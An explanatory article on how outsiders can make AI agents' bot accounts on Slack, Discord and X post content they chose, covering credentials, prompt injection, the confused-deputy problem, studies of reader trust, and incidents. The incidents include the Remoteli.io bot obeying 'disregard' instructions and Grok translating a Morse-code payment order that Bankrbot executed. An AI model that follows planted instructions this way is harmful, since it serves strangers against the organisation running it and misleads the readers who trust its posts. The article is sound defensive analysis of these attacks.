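# Impersonation through an AI agent's bot account on chat platforms

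## How chat platforms identify a bot

A bot account is an account that software uses to post messages on a chat platform such as Slack, Microsoft Teams or Discord. Companies have long used bot accounts for routine notices, such as calendar reminders and warnings that a server is down. AI agents, meaning language models that can take actions by calling software tools, now post through the same kind of account.

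Colleagues tend to assume that a bot's post comes from the service named above it. That assumption is fairly safe for a calendar reminder, because a programmer wrote the text in advance. An AI agent writes each post anew and may draw on text written by strangers. Someone with no right to speak through the account may therefore be able to influence what the agent posts, and the post will still appear under the agent's usual name. How far readers can trust that name depends on what the platform checks before displaying it. Slack, a workplace chat service, documents its checks in some detail and is the main example here.

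### Workspaces, apps and credentials

A workspace is an organisation's own area on Slack, where its members talk and connect other software. Members talk mostly in channels, each usually devoted to a team, project or topic, but can also send direct messages. Slack defines an "app" in its glossary as any internal or third-party software that integrates with the service, so a commercial calendar, an in-house script and an AI agent can all be apps. According to Slack's guide to apps, any member of a workspace can install one by default, but owners and administrators can restrict this.

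An app posts in its own name through a bot account, which Slack calls a "bot user". A bot account is a kind of service account, a non-human account that an organisation sets up for software. Instead of a password, the app uses a bot token, a secret string that lets software act as the bot account. Slack's *Tokens* describes bot tokens as tied to the app rather than to an individual, so the app keeps running after the company deactivates the account of the employee who installed it.

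Software can also act as a particular person if it holds that person's user token, and Slack then treats whatever it writes as though the person had written it. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) says that colleagues see the member's name on a message sent with a user token and the app's name on one sent with a bot token. For agents, this is the choice between agent identity, where the agent acts under its own accounts, and delegated identity, where it uses the accounts and permissions of whoever made the request.

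A token alone permits nothing. It needs scopes, which are named permissions attached to it. An app has no access by default, according to Slack's *Scopes*, and asks for the scopes it needs at installation, when a member of the workspace sees the request and approves it. The scope for posting is `chat:write`, and it comes in two forms: attached to a bot token it lets the app post as itself, attached to a user token it lets the app post as the person who authorised it. (Further scopes decide where a bot may post.)

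Software that only needs to send notices can use a simpler method, an incoming webhook, which is a secret web address that posts whatever it receives to a chat channel. The sender needs no separate token because the address contains the secret, so anyone who obtains the address can post through it. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* warns developers to keep the address out of public code, and Slack searches for leaked addresses and revokes them. The damage from a leak is somewhat limited because each webhook posts to only one channel, and the sender cannot change the name and picture shown with a message or use the webhook to delete it.

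### The path of an ordinary post

Suppose a company's build system has finished a new version of a product and has to announce it in an engineering channel. The system sends Slack's servers a request containing the bot token, the channel's identifier and the text of the announcement. *chat.postMessage method*, Slack's reference page for this command, lists the errors that can result, and these show much of what Slack checks.

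Slack rejects a message if the token is invalid, expired or revoked, and it can reject a valid token if the request comes from a network address that the workspace does not allow. A token without the `chat:write` permission produces the error `missing_scope`. Slack also rejects messages to channels that do not exist, are archived or are read-only. A message must not be empty, and its layout must follow Slack's format. Slack cuts off text beyond 40,000 characters.

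If the request passes, Slack stores the message, returns a timestamp that identifies it, and displays the text in the channel under the sender's name, picture and a mark showing that the sender is an app. Slack generally allows an app to post about one message per second in a given channel and several hundred per minute across a workspace, so someone misusing a credential can post several messages in a channel before anyone has finished reading the first.

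None of the listed errors covers text that the app's owner did not choose. Slack could hardly check for this, because it receives only the finished text, with no record of how the software produced it. The sender label therefore shows only that some software presented a valid credential for this app and had permission to post in this channel. It does not show who chose the words, who asked for them, or whether anyone at the company saw them before the app posted them.

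So the announcement in the engineering channel looks the same whether the build system wrote it as intended, a thief sent it with a copied token, or the build system copied in a sentence that an outsider had planted in the release notes. Token theft is an old problem with known remedies, such as revoking the token. When an outsider plants a sentence, nobody has stolen anything, and all of Slack's checks give the correct result.

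### Changing the name and picture

Some Slack apps can also change the name in the label. According to Slack's *chat:write.customize scope*, an app with both `chat:write.customize` and `chat:write` can send messages "with a customized username and avatar". The software includes a name of its choice in the request, along with an image URL or emoji code, and Slack shows these in place of the app's own name and picture.

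Customising the name on a bot's posts has honest uses. In *Cannot post a message as a user via an application/bot* (jpventura, 2024), a discussion in Slack's public code repository, a respondent named seratch explained that the feature exists to represent exchanges between bots and various users within one thread. Seratch added that a post with a customised name is still a bot's post. To post as a real member, an app needs that member's approval and a user token, and a post made with a user token cannot carry a customised name or picture.

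Slack's servers can detect the difference much more easily than a reader can. Slack acknowledges that apps can use the feature to post messages that appear to come from a user in the conversation, with that user's photograph. It calls this a powerful ability and requires that the user has given permission, that the message follows from something the user did, and that the app makes clear in advance that it will post this way. These are rules of conduct for developers, but the name is free text and the request has no field for evidence that the person named has agreed. The member who installs the app grants the scope once, and that grant covers every name the app later chooses.

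The same documentation is inconsistent about where a message addressed to a person's user ID appears. In the passage on customised messages, Slack states that it appears in the person's direct messages with Slack itself, the system account, which is an even more trusted sender. Elsewhere on the page, Slack says that it arrives in the app's own conversation with the person. A developer would have to test which holds for a given app.

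*Slack Attack* (Jennings, 2023), written for the security company Push Security, is the fullest public demonstration of how much a reader can still see of a bot message's real sender. Jennings connected the automation service make.com to a Slack workspace and had it post under a colleague's name and photograph. The message looked almost identical to one from that colleague, apart from a small "APP" tag after the name. Clicking the name opened the details of Integromat, the old name under which make.com's app still ran, instead of showing an email address as it would for a real member. A suspicious reader could therefore find the app, but not the employee who had connected it.

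In a second demonstration, Jennings wrote to a chief financial officer about paying an invoice, then had the bot post an approval in the same conversation under the chief executive's name. A human account could not easily do this, because when a member changes their name or picture, Slack also updates all of that member's earlier messages. An app can use a different name for each message without changing earlier ones.

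Jennings, who works for a vendor with a product to sell, tested the interface in October 2023, and its exact appearance may have changed since. The data attached to each message is better established. According to Slack's *bot_message message*, a message from a current app carries two fields, `bot_id` and `bot_profile`, that mark it as a bot's, and a customised name only overrides the default. Software can use the `bot_id` to look up the bot's usual name and picture. Slack sometimes shows both names. In *Custom bot name/icon inconsistently applied to automated Slack message*, GH8832678 (2025) reported that a bot renamed "Robot" appeared under that name in its thread but as "Zapier", the automation service behind it, in search results.

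A program can always detect a borrowed name by checking the `bot_id`, and a person can detect one by noticing a small tag and clicking through to the app's profile. Neither check helps when an agent posts under its own usual name, because the name, tag, profile and `bot_id` are all correct. Renaming is a weakness, but someone who can influence what an agent writes doesn't need to use it.

### Marking a message as automated

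Slack has added features that tell people they are dealing with an agent. Slack's *Developing an agent* lists a scope, `assistant:write`, that among other things makes Slack's interface label an app as an agent. Since August 2026, an agent's "About" tab has also shown its entry in Slack's app marketplace, as Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026) announced. Slack's other measures are advice to developers. Slack's *Agent design* asks them to name an agent for its function, give it a clearly non-human picture, add a note that a language model wrote the text, and write "on behalf of" a user when the agent acts for one. The stated aim is that nobody should have to wonder whether they are talking to a person or a machine. That aim is worthwhile, but it doesn't address who chose the words, and the rest of the product works somewhat against it. In its August round-up of new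 features, Slack (2026) advertised that threads with agents now work like conversations with any teammate.

Other platforms divide the work of labelling differently. In Microsoft Teams, the bot's own code has to request an "AI generated" badge for each message. Microsoft's *Best practices* recommends doing so, but a message without the badge may still come from a model. Teams itself detects and labels outside assistant bots that join meetings, a feature that covers attendance and not chat posts. Microsoft (2026) expected to complete its rollout by October 2026. Discord, like Slack, puts an app tag on bots' messages, but it lets the holder of a webhook address choose a name and picture for each message, which Slack forbids. On X, a public social network, the account holder switches on the label for an automated account and links that account to the one that manages it.

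### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools with a description of each, such as one that searches support tickets and one that posts to a channel. In a tool call, the model's output names a tool and supplies its inputs, and an ordinary program reads that output and carries out the action. For a post, the model writes the channel and the message, and the program attaches the bot token and sends Slack the same kind of request as the build system sent. The token doesn't have to appear in the model's input. Developers can build such a tool themselves or use a ready-made one, such as the server Slack offers, which uses an open standard called the Model Context Protocol to let AI apps search channels and send messages.

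The program then adds the result of the tool call to the model's input, and the model continues, perhaps with another call. This may happen several times before the agent posts anything, and each time the input grows to include what the tool returned, such as web pages, tickets or emails. The input may also include colleagues' messages, since Slack explains to developers how to fetch the earlier messages in a thread and choose which to put in the model's prompt. So when the model writes a post, much of its input may come from people who have no authority over the agent.

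Prompt injection means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A customer's support ticket might describe a real fault, then add a line asking the assistant that processes the ticket to post an announcement. If the model complies, the customer has got the company's agent to post the message without needing the company's credentials.

A language model receives the developer's directions, the user's request and the ticket as one long sequence of text, and it produces its output from the whole sequence. Nothing guarantees that it will treat the ticket only as material and the developer's directions as instructions. A carefully written database program avoids this problem by sending the command and the customer's text through separate routes, so nothing a customer types can become a command, however it is worded. Developers can put markers around the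 ticket and train the model to give their directions priority over anything inside the markers. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the ticket, but this priority is only a habit learned in training, and unusual wording may defeat it.

The model also shouldn't ignore every instruction it reads, because a user may properly ask an agent to carry out the steps in a document or do what a colleague requested in a thread. The same sentence, such as "send this summary to the finance channel", may be a legitimate request in one place and an attack in another. To tell the two apart, the model has to infer who is speaking and what the user meant to authorise.

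Slack tells agent developers that integrating with AI carries an inherent risk of prompt injection. For its own AI features, Slack says it has measures that "reduce the risk" and a filter on web addresses to prevent phishing. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, about the platform's built-in tool for answering questions from a workspace's messages. An attacker's text in a public channel could cause Slack AI to show another user a phishing link in its answer. In a further version, which Willison (2024) summarised under the same title, clicking the link sent private data to the attacker's server.

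The victim in that case had asked Slack AI a question and received the planted text as its reply. The reply went only to that person, who knew what they had asked. An agent with a posting tool can post such text to a whole channel, where most members asked nothing and can judge where the message came from only by its sender label.

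## What counts as impersonation through a bot account

Impersonation through a bot account occurs when someone who is not entitled to speak through a genuine bot account chooses the content of a post that appears under it. Content means what the post claims or asks readers to do, not its exact wording. An outsider who gets a recruiting agent to announce the wrong candidate as the strongest has chosen the content, even if the model wrote every sentence. Choosing also implies that the person intended the account to post that message.

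The organisation that runs the account decides who is entitled to a say in what it posts. A company might let its IT staff make announcements through a help-desk agent, let any employee ask the agent a question, and give customers no say. Slack's permissions don't cover these distinctions. They are a matter of company policy, which many companies have probably never written down.

### Lookalikes, staged workspaces, theft and error

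The best-known fake bot on Slack was a person, Tom McKay. After leaving the technology site Gizmodo in 2022, he kept his Slack account by disguising it as Slackbot, the platform's built-in assistant, as Livneh (2024) recounts in *Breach Debrief*. He used an angrier version of Slackbot's picture and replaced one letter of its name with a lookalike character. He sent colleagues a "Slackbot fact of the day", and management didn't notice for months. Nieman Lab's *A former Gizmodo writer changed his name to Slackbot and stayed undetected* quotes a former colleague who was not surprised.

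McKay's was a human account with a false label, so it falls outside the definition. *Spear phishing with Slackbot for fun and profit* describes how a careful reader could spot such a fake. The full profile shows the account's other name, and the real Slackbot's profile has a small heart icon and different buttons. According to the essay, probably no one would check these after a message warning that their password was about to expire. Slack rejected the exact name "Slackbot" but allowed slightly altered versions.

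In other cases the whole workspace is fake. *Instant messaging services abused for phishing redirection* (Diallo, 2025), written for the identity company Okta, describes a group that set up its own Slack workspaces and gave the administrators the names and photographs of real employees at the companies it was targeting. The group invited staff to join and sent them messages, for instance about a new payroll system, that linked to fake login pages. Okta found in its own test that the target did not have to accept the invitation, because Slack still sent a genuine email notification of each direct message from the fake colleague.

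In March 2026, attackers used a more elaborate deception against the lead maintainer of Axios, a widely used software package. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers built a Slack workspace with company branding, channels, users and a message history. The deception ended with the attackers publishing two malicious versions of the package. Here too the platform was real, but the attackers did not use the impersonated company's own accounts.

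A post sent with a stolen bot token meets the definition, since the thief chooses what the real account posts. Replacing the token shuts out the thief, but planted text can still steer the agent as easily as before.

If a model misreads a ticket and announces an outage that never happened, it misleads colleagues, but this is not impersonation because nobody chose the announcement. The distinction matters mainly for prevention, since a model that makes fewer such mistakes may still follow planted instructions.

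### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it into using that authority for them. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in the system directory where it was stored, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

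Hardy said the compiler "serves two masters" because it had authority both from the customer who ran it and from its own permission over the directory. It had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Making the compiler refuse every file in the system directory would not have worked, because some users might have had proper access to the directory, and banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

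Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

Much of this applies to an agent on Slack. The company authorizes the agent to post, but the agent also takes in text from people who have no such authority. It can end up using the company's authority for their purposes even though every permission check works correctly, as the operating system's checks did.

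The analogy is imperfect in other ways. Tymshare's compiler had a separate field for the file name, so the customer's request was clear and the only ambiguity was whose authority applied. A language model may fail to distinguish a request from a description of one, because both arrive in the same stream of text. The customer also ran the compiler directly and was entitled to do so, whereas the author of a planted ticket may have no right to use the agent, and the colleague who starts the agent may not know what the ticket contains.

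The more important difference, I would argue on the facts of Hardy's case, lies in what went wrong with the output.

The debugging text was harmless, and the damage came from writing it to the wrong file. An agent's post may go to the right channel and still do damage through what it tells people there, so Hardy's remedy, capabilities, can only help so much. The security company Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), and an agent that holds a reference to only one channel cannot post in any other. But the agent can use that reference to post a planted sentence as easily as a proper one. The harm also depends on people believing the post, which no permission system controls.

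### The argument about the sender label

The case for treating this as a distinct problem rests on three premises:

1. Readers take the sender label as evidence of who vouches for a message.
2. Text from outsiders can partly determine what an agent posts.
3. The label is the same whether or not it did.

Readers therefore cannot tell from the label whether someone entitled to speak through the account chose the content. This is true whatever readers' habits are, but it matters because they trust the label.

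The best established of these claims is that the label stays the same, since Slack's documented checks cover the credential and not the origin of the text. This conclusion holds only for the label, and readers may have other evidence. A post may link to the ticket behind it, carry a note that the agent is acting "on behalf of" someone, or just sound odd. Such a note is useful evidence if ordinary code adds the requester's name, but if the model writes the note, planted text can influence it along with the rest of the post.

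The label doesn't help readers tell planted posts from proper ones, because it appears on both. If planted posts are rare, someone who trusts every labelled post may still be right nearly all the time, but the risk is higher for the kinds of posts that attackers choose to plant. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's posts is planted, that only ten of the 10,000 ask readers to sign in somewhere, and that the planted post is one of those ten. Someone who trusts every post will be wrong once in 10,000 times, but a request to sign in has a one in ten chance of being the attacker's.

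The premise about outsiders' text requires only that some planted instructions succeed, so it holds even if developers train models to resist them and many attempts fail. A harder objection is that the premise also covers ordinary use. An agent that summarises support tickets is useful because the tickets affect what it posts, so every summary is partly the work of outsiders. The definition therefore requires more than the influence a customer has on a summary by reporting a fault. The customer must choose what the company appears to vouch for, for example by getting the agent to announce something as the company's own message.

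### Whether readers trust what a bot posts

The premise about readers is the least certain. Staff may already discount what bots post, and there is little direct evidence from workplace chat either way. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey study of personalised phishing messages, leaves workplace messaging platforms to future research. Unit 42 argues that requests that would look suspicious in an email can look routine in an authenticated chat. It also reports that its alerts about malicious activity involving collaboration tools more than quadrupled in a year, but this is a vendor's own figure and measures attacks rather than readers' trust.

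Email sent from inside an organisation is the nearest well-studied case. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with a university's security team to send 9,129 employees simulated phishing emails that appeared to come from internal senders. About 21.5% of recipients clicked the link when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, and 4.7% when it seemed to come from a colleague they did not know. The rate was 8.4% for an organisational address, such as one for events, which is the closest match to a bot account.

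These figures don't isolate the effect of the sender, because the topic changed too. The supervisor's email was about professional development, the organisation's was about eclipse glasses, and the stranger's was a job offer. The study also had no outside sender for comparison. The researchers later surveyed 463 people who had entered data on the linked page. Only 34 replied, and they rated the internal address 4.77 out of 5 as a reason for trusting the email, compared with 3.43 for urgency.

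Real attacks suggest that most colleagues are harder to fool. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, searched 113 million emails from 92 organisations and found 154 hijacked employee accounts that had sent phishing emails. At least 11% of the attackers went on to take over another account in the same organisation, but the median successful attacker targeted 542 colleagues for each new account. The researchers say they may have undercounted successes. They counted a victim only if the attacker then sent phishing emails from the victim's account too, so their measure would miss someone who merely believed a false announcement.

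Ho and colleagues also found that 27 of the 107 hijacked accounts that received replies from recipients sent back a false reassurance. Asking an agent whether its own post is genuine may work no better, since the planted text may still be in its input when it answers.

Experiments with chatbots test more directly whether people discount advice from software. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an adviser, and answer again. Participants relied on a language model 83% of the time and on another person 65% of the time. They learned to discount a model that was always wrong, but only if they were told the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that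 was always right. Colleagues in a chat channel seldom get feedback that quickly. However, the experiment used difficult quiz questions in a private conversation, and people may be less easily led on subjects they know.

A small study in a more realistic setting supports that qualification. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The researchers secretly made the chatbot give bad advice for the last two of the five tasks. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most sceptical when the advice clashed with what they knew, as with advice to turn off the screen lock, but they generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once.

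Warnings make people somewhat more likely to notice that an agent is behaving unusually. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. After a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% when a small warning accompanied every response and 25% when an alert interrupted their work. Slack's app tag is most like the small warning, but it doesn't warn of any particular risk. The participants had given the agent the task themselves, so they may have been more trusting than someone who comes across a post in a channel.

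How a bot presents itself also matters, because an official label can make people both more trusting and more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that community health workers rejected correct advice 25% of the time from a bot presented as a friend and 9.5% of the time from one presented as the health department. The official bot also made them slow down and judge better which advice to accept.

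The studies support a modest version of the premise. Many people give weight to an internal sender or a software adviser, but less when they know the subject or see the errors. An attacker would do best with a claim that colleagues cannot easily check, such as a change to a procedure they rarely use.

### Hard cases

An agent might post a message that it quotes from a named customer, telling all staff to reset their passwords at a link. This is not impersonation, because the company vouches only that the customer wrote the message, which is true. The post may still do harm if someone follows the link. If the customer's text got the agent to post the quotation in a channel where it didn't belong, the customer has misused the account, but without a false claim about who is speaking.

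A false document is harder to classify, because it may contain no instruction. If the agent posts "according to the attached report, the service will close on Friday", readers know whose claim it is, but if it leaves out the source, the claim appears to be the company's. This is impersonation if the document's author wrote the falsehood so that the agent would repeat it, because the author has then chosen the company's message. If the author made an honest mistake, it is not impersonation, and the agent is at fault for omitting the source. The posts may be identical in both cases, and the company may never learn what the author intended, so a defence has to treat them the same way.

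An authorised member of the channel might instead ask the agent to post a misleading announcement. If the company lets that person make announcements through the agent, this is ordinary dishonesty, like a press officer putting a lie in a press release. If the person is only allowed to ask the agent questions, it is impersonation by an insider. This is the case closest to Hardy's, in which a customer was allowed to run the compiler but not to write to the billing file. If the company has never decided who may make announcements through its agent, it is unclear whether the post counts as impersonation.

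Some agents keep notes between tasks, and an outsider may get a false fact into those notes, such as a wrong telephone number for the payroll office. Weeks later, an employee asks for the number and the agent posts the wrong one. This counts as impersonation because the outsider chose what the agent would tell people and had no right to. The employee's request was proper and may have contained no outside text, so investigators will have to trace the number back to the task in which the agent first stored it.

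## Precedents: bot accounts made to post other people's words

Outsiders have been posting through other people's bot accounts for at least a decade. Some obtained a credential, while others only sent the account text that led its own software to make the post. Most of the known cases come from public platforms, where anyone can see the posts. A company with the same problem in its own Slack has little reason to publicise it, so these cases are better evidence of how such attacks work than of how common they are.

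### Stolen or exposed credentials

In 2016 the security company Detectify searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code, for Slack tokens. They were easy to find because every token began with one of a few short prefixes followed by a hyphen, and GitHub's search treated the prefix as a separate word. Detectify's *Slack bot token leakage exposing business critical information* reports finding 626 user tokens and 879 bot tokens. The owners included large companies, payment providers and health care providers. Many of the tokens were in the code of hobby projects, such as a bot that reminded colleagues to stretch. Others were in program logs that developers had pasted into public requests for help.

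Detectify treated this mainly as a leak of information. At the time, anyone with a bot token could read every message in a workspace's channels, and the token's owner could not restrict it to particular functions. The researchers found database passwords and logins for internal services among the messages and files. Companies they contacted often said they hadn't known that a token gave so much access. A stranger could presumably also have used the tokens to post, since Detectify notes that each behaved like a separate user, but Detectify did not report anyone doing so. Its count is therefore evidence only of how many bot accounts a stranger could have posted through.

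Slack at first closed Detectify's report without action because it considered customers chiefly responsible for keeping their tokens private. It later revoked the tokens, told the affected teams, and said it would search for leaked tokens itself from then on.

Webhook addresses leaked in the same way, and in larger numbers. LevelBlue's *Slack phishing attacks using webhooks*, a 2020 write-up by the research group AlienLabs, reports that a GitHub search returned 130,989 pieces of public code containing Slack webhook addresses, most of which included the secret part. Developers may have been careless with them because a webhook can only post, not read, so a leaked one seems to put no data at risk.

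AlienLabs demonstrated a way round this that began with a fake post. The researcher created a Slack app called "Webhook Configuration" that asked for permission to read files, then used a webhook to post a notice that the channel's webhook settings needed updating. The notice linked to Slack's own page for installing the app. If a member approved the installation, the app received a token that let the researcher download every file that member could open. The victim visited only Slack's site, so the usual advice to check the web address would not have helped.

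The demonstration also showed that anyone with a webhook's address could post to a channel other than the one its owner had chosen by naming that channel in the request. If an administrator had created the webhook, this could include channels where only administrators were allowed to post. AlienLabs asked Slack to restrict each webhook to the channel chosen at setup, and Slack's current documentation describes this restriction. Slack replied in April 2020 that webhooks are safe as long as they remain secret, and that it already searched GitHub for exposed ones and disabled them. Like Detectify, AlienLabs described what an attacker could do but did not record a real attack.

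In 2022, attackers caused real losses on Discord, a chat platform popular with people who traded NFTs. An NFT is a record on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, that typically marks someone as the owner of a digital picture. Projects announced sales of new NFTs in their Discord servers. Popular sales could end within minutes, so members were used to following a link at once and approving a payment from their cryptocurrency wallet. An attacker who posted a false announcement could therefore take a member's money, or the NFTs already in the wallet, before anyone questioned it.

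On 1 April 2022 the Bored Ape Yacht Club, one of the most valuable of these projects, warned members not to buy anything announced on Discord because someone had briefly compromised a webhook in its server. The thief stole at least one NFT from a sister collection. In May a bot in the server of OpenSea, then the largest NFT marketplace, announced a partnership with YouTube and offered a free pass through a fraudulent link. OpenSea said fewer than ten wallets were affected. The same month several projects reported fraudulent sales posted through MEE6, a widely used bot that welcomes and moderates server members. MEE6's operator reportedly traced the posts to an employee's compromised account.

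The MEE6 case is the most troubling of these for a company that buys its agent from a supplier. The projects had given a supplier's bot the right to post, and the attacker got in through the supplier. One compromised account could therefore reach many servers at once, even though the projects had not leaked anything.

No one has published a good figure for the losses caused by bots alone. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in July 2022 that compromised Discord servers had cost NFT buyers about $22 million since May. That figure includes many attacks through human administrators' accounts, so it is at best an upper limit on losses through bot accounts. Projects that deleted the posts and revoked the webhooks still could not reverse the payments.

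The largest known exposure of accounts meant for AI agents was at Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. Each agent posted with a secret key, and Moltbook stored all the keys in a database that it had not properly secured against public access. The technology site 404 Media reported at the end of January that the researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw, which would have let anyone take over any agent on the site. The security company Wiz found it separately and counted about 1.5 million exposed keys and 35,000 email addresses. Wiz also found that it could alter existing posts without a key.

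Moltbook closed the database within hours of the warnings. Neither report established that an outsider had already posted maliciously as someone else's agent, but this would be hard to detect because a post made with a copied key looks the same as any other. Owners who had kept their own copy of the key safe would have been as exposed as everyone else. O'Reilly was concerned about agents that belonged to well-known people, because a false statement or fraudulent investment posted by one of them might have spread widely before its owner noticed.

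### Accounts steered by input alone

In February 2015, an employee of the news site Gawker got Coca-Cola's Twitter account to post lines from *Mein Kampf* without having its password. Coca-Cola had started a campaign in which people replied to unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. An automated program then arranged the words of each unpleasant tweet into a picture, such as a dog or a balloon animal, and posted it from Coca-Cola's account. The program largely ignored what the words meant. After Gawker noticed that it had turned a white supremacist slogan into a picture of a dog, the employee built a bot that tweeted *Mein Kampf* line by line and tagged each line with the hashtag. Coca-Cola's account republished several of the lines before the company suspended the campaign.

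No language model was involved, and the program worked as designed. Coca-Cola had invited the public to supply words, so it is debatable whether this was impersonation as the previous section defines it. The company presumably did not mean to let strangers publish Hitler's words under its name, but it had no rule that would have stopped them. Few readers would have thought that Coca-Cola agreed with the text, and the harm was embarrassment.

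Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users found that Tay would repeat a sentence if they asked it to, so they could dictate its posts word for word. Tay was also designed to adapt to the people it talked with, and its unprompted replies became offensive as well. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In an apology two days later, Peter Lee, who then ran Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users and said that the company had failed to prepare for this particular kind of abuse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an entry about a later case, lists 28 news reports on Tay among its related incidents, so people who built public bots afterwards probably knew about the case.

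Users who dictated a sentence to Tay affected one post, while those who taught it an attitude affected its replies to people who had no part in the attack. Removing the repeat function would have prevented only the dictated posts. The taught attitude resembles the false telephone number stored by the agent in the previous section, because in both cases the harmful post comes later, in reply to an innocent message.

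In September 2022, people used written instructions to steer a language model on a company's public account, apparently for the first time. Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site, ran a Twitter bot that looked for tweets about remote work and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write cheerful replies. Users discovered that if they mentioned remote work and then told the bot to disregard its earlier directions, it would often do what they asked next. The term for this technique, "prompt injection", was only a few days old. The bot accepted responsibility for the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and threatened the president. The company took it down.

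The bot's readers knew it was a joke because Twitter showed each reply beneath the tweet that had caused it. Anyone puzzled by a confession about *Challenger* could read the instruction in the tweet above. An agent's post in a workplace channel often appears without the instruction that prompted it.

Grok, xAI's chatbot on X (formerly Twitter), has a far larger audience. Users tag its account in a public post, and it replies publicly. In early 2025 xAI's model apparently searched X for relevant posts whenever it prepared an answer. Willison (2025) called this one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for prompt injection. He shared a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who had posted a made-up word and an instruction about it. When someone later used the word in a question, Grok followed the instruction and replied with a haiku praising a product that Stelzer had named. The person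 asking did not need to have seen Stelzer's post.

In September 2025, Guardio Labs, a security research group, reported that fraudsters were using Grok's replies to spread links. The fraudsters paid X to promote video posts, many with adult content. X restricts links in promoted posts, so the fraudsters put a link in the small field below the video that names its source, which X's checks apparently did not cover. They then asked Grok in a reply where the video came from, and Grok answered with the link from that field in clickable form. Some of the links led to fake security checks and to software that steals passwords. According to Guardio, individual promoted posts had reached hundreds of thousands of people, and some had reached millions.

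The attackers in this scheme asked Grok an ordinary question with no hidden instruction, and Grok accurately gave the link that the field contained. Training a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads would therefore not prevent this. The answer was harmful because it moved the link from a field where X kept it inactive to a post by an account that X's users know and X promotes. Nati Tal, who led the research, reported the technique to X and said he had received only unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had his report.

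### Grok and Bankrbot

In the most costly of these cases, another bot, Bankrbot, relied on Grok's post. Bankrbot is the X account of Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading service that takes plain-language requests, including public X posts addressed to that account. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it. Grok's account got one this way, although nobody at xAI seems to have asked for it.

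Grok's wallet became valuable by accident. Peaster (2025) reports in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that a user asked Grok on 7 March 2025 to suggest a name for a new cryptocurrency token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user had Bankr create the token. Within three days, all the DRB in existence was worth $38 million on paper. Bankr's system credited Grok as the token's creator, so a share of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet.

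Later that day, a user got Grok to send them about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) from those fees. In response, Bankr announced that its bot would no longer reply to Grok. The block was crude, but it addressed the cause by stopping Bankrbot from treating Grok's posts as requests. Peaster reports that the wallet collected more than $600,000 in further fees over the following week.

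On 4 May 2026 someone drained much of Grok's crypto wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account. The attacker posted a payment instruction on X in Morse code, possibly with other formatting tricks, and had Grok translate it. Grok's public reply gave the instruction in plain English and tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a request from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the address in it.

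Morse code probably helped only with Grok, the first of the two bots. A filter that looks for payment requests may not recognise one in Morse code, and translation is a task Grok is meant to perform. Bankrbot, the second bot, received ordinary English. The earlier theft of 4 ETH also suggests that an attacker could succeed without Morse code, so teaching Grok to be wary of it would leave most of the problem in place.

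According to most accounts, before posting the message, the attacker sent Grok's wallet an NFT that serves as a membership card for Bankr's paying users. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that this enabled the wallet's full ability to make transfers. If so, Bankr let a stranger expand what the wallet could do without its owner's consent, which is a separate mistake from obeying Grok's post. However, Cryptoast's French report, *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, can be read as saying that the attacker enrolled their own wallet, and CryptoSlate treats the card as one part of the permissions rather than the whole explanation.

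#### What the transaction record shows

There is no serious doubt that the transfer happened. It took place on Base, a public blockchain where anyone can look up transactions. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier, the receiving address and the block number, 45,543,997. Bankrbot also announced the transfer on X. The record shows that 3 billion DRB left a wallet labelled as Grok's and where the tokens went, but it cannot show why Bankrbot made the transfer.

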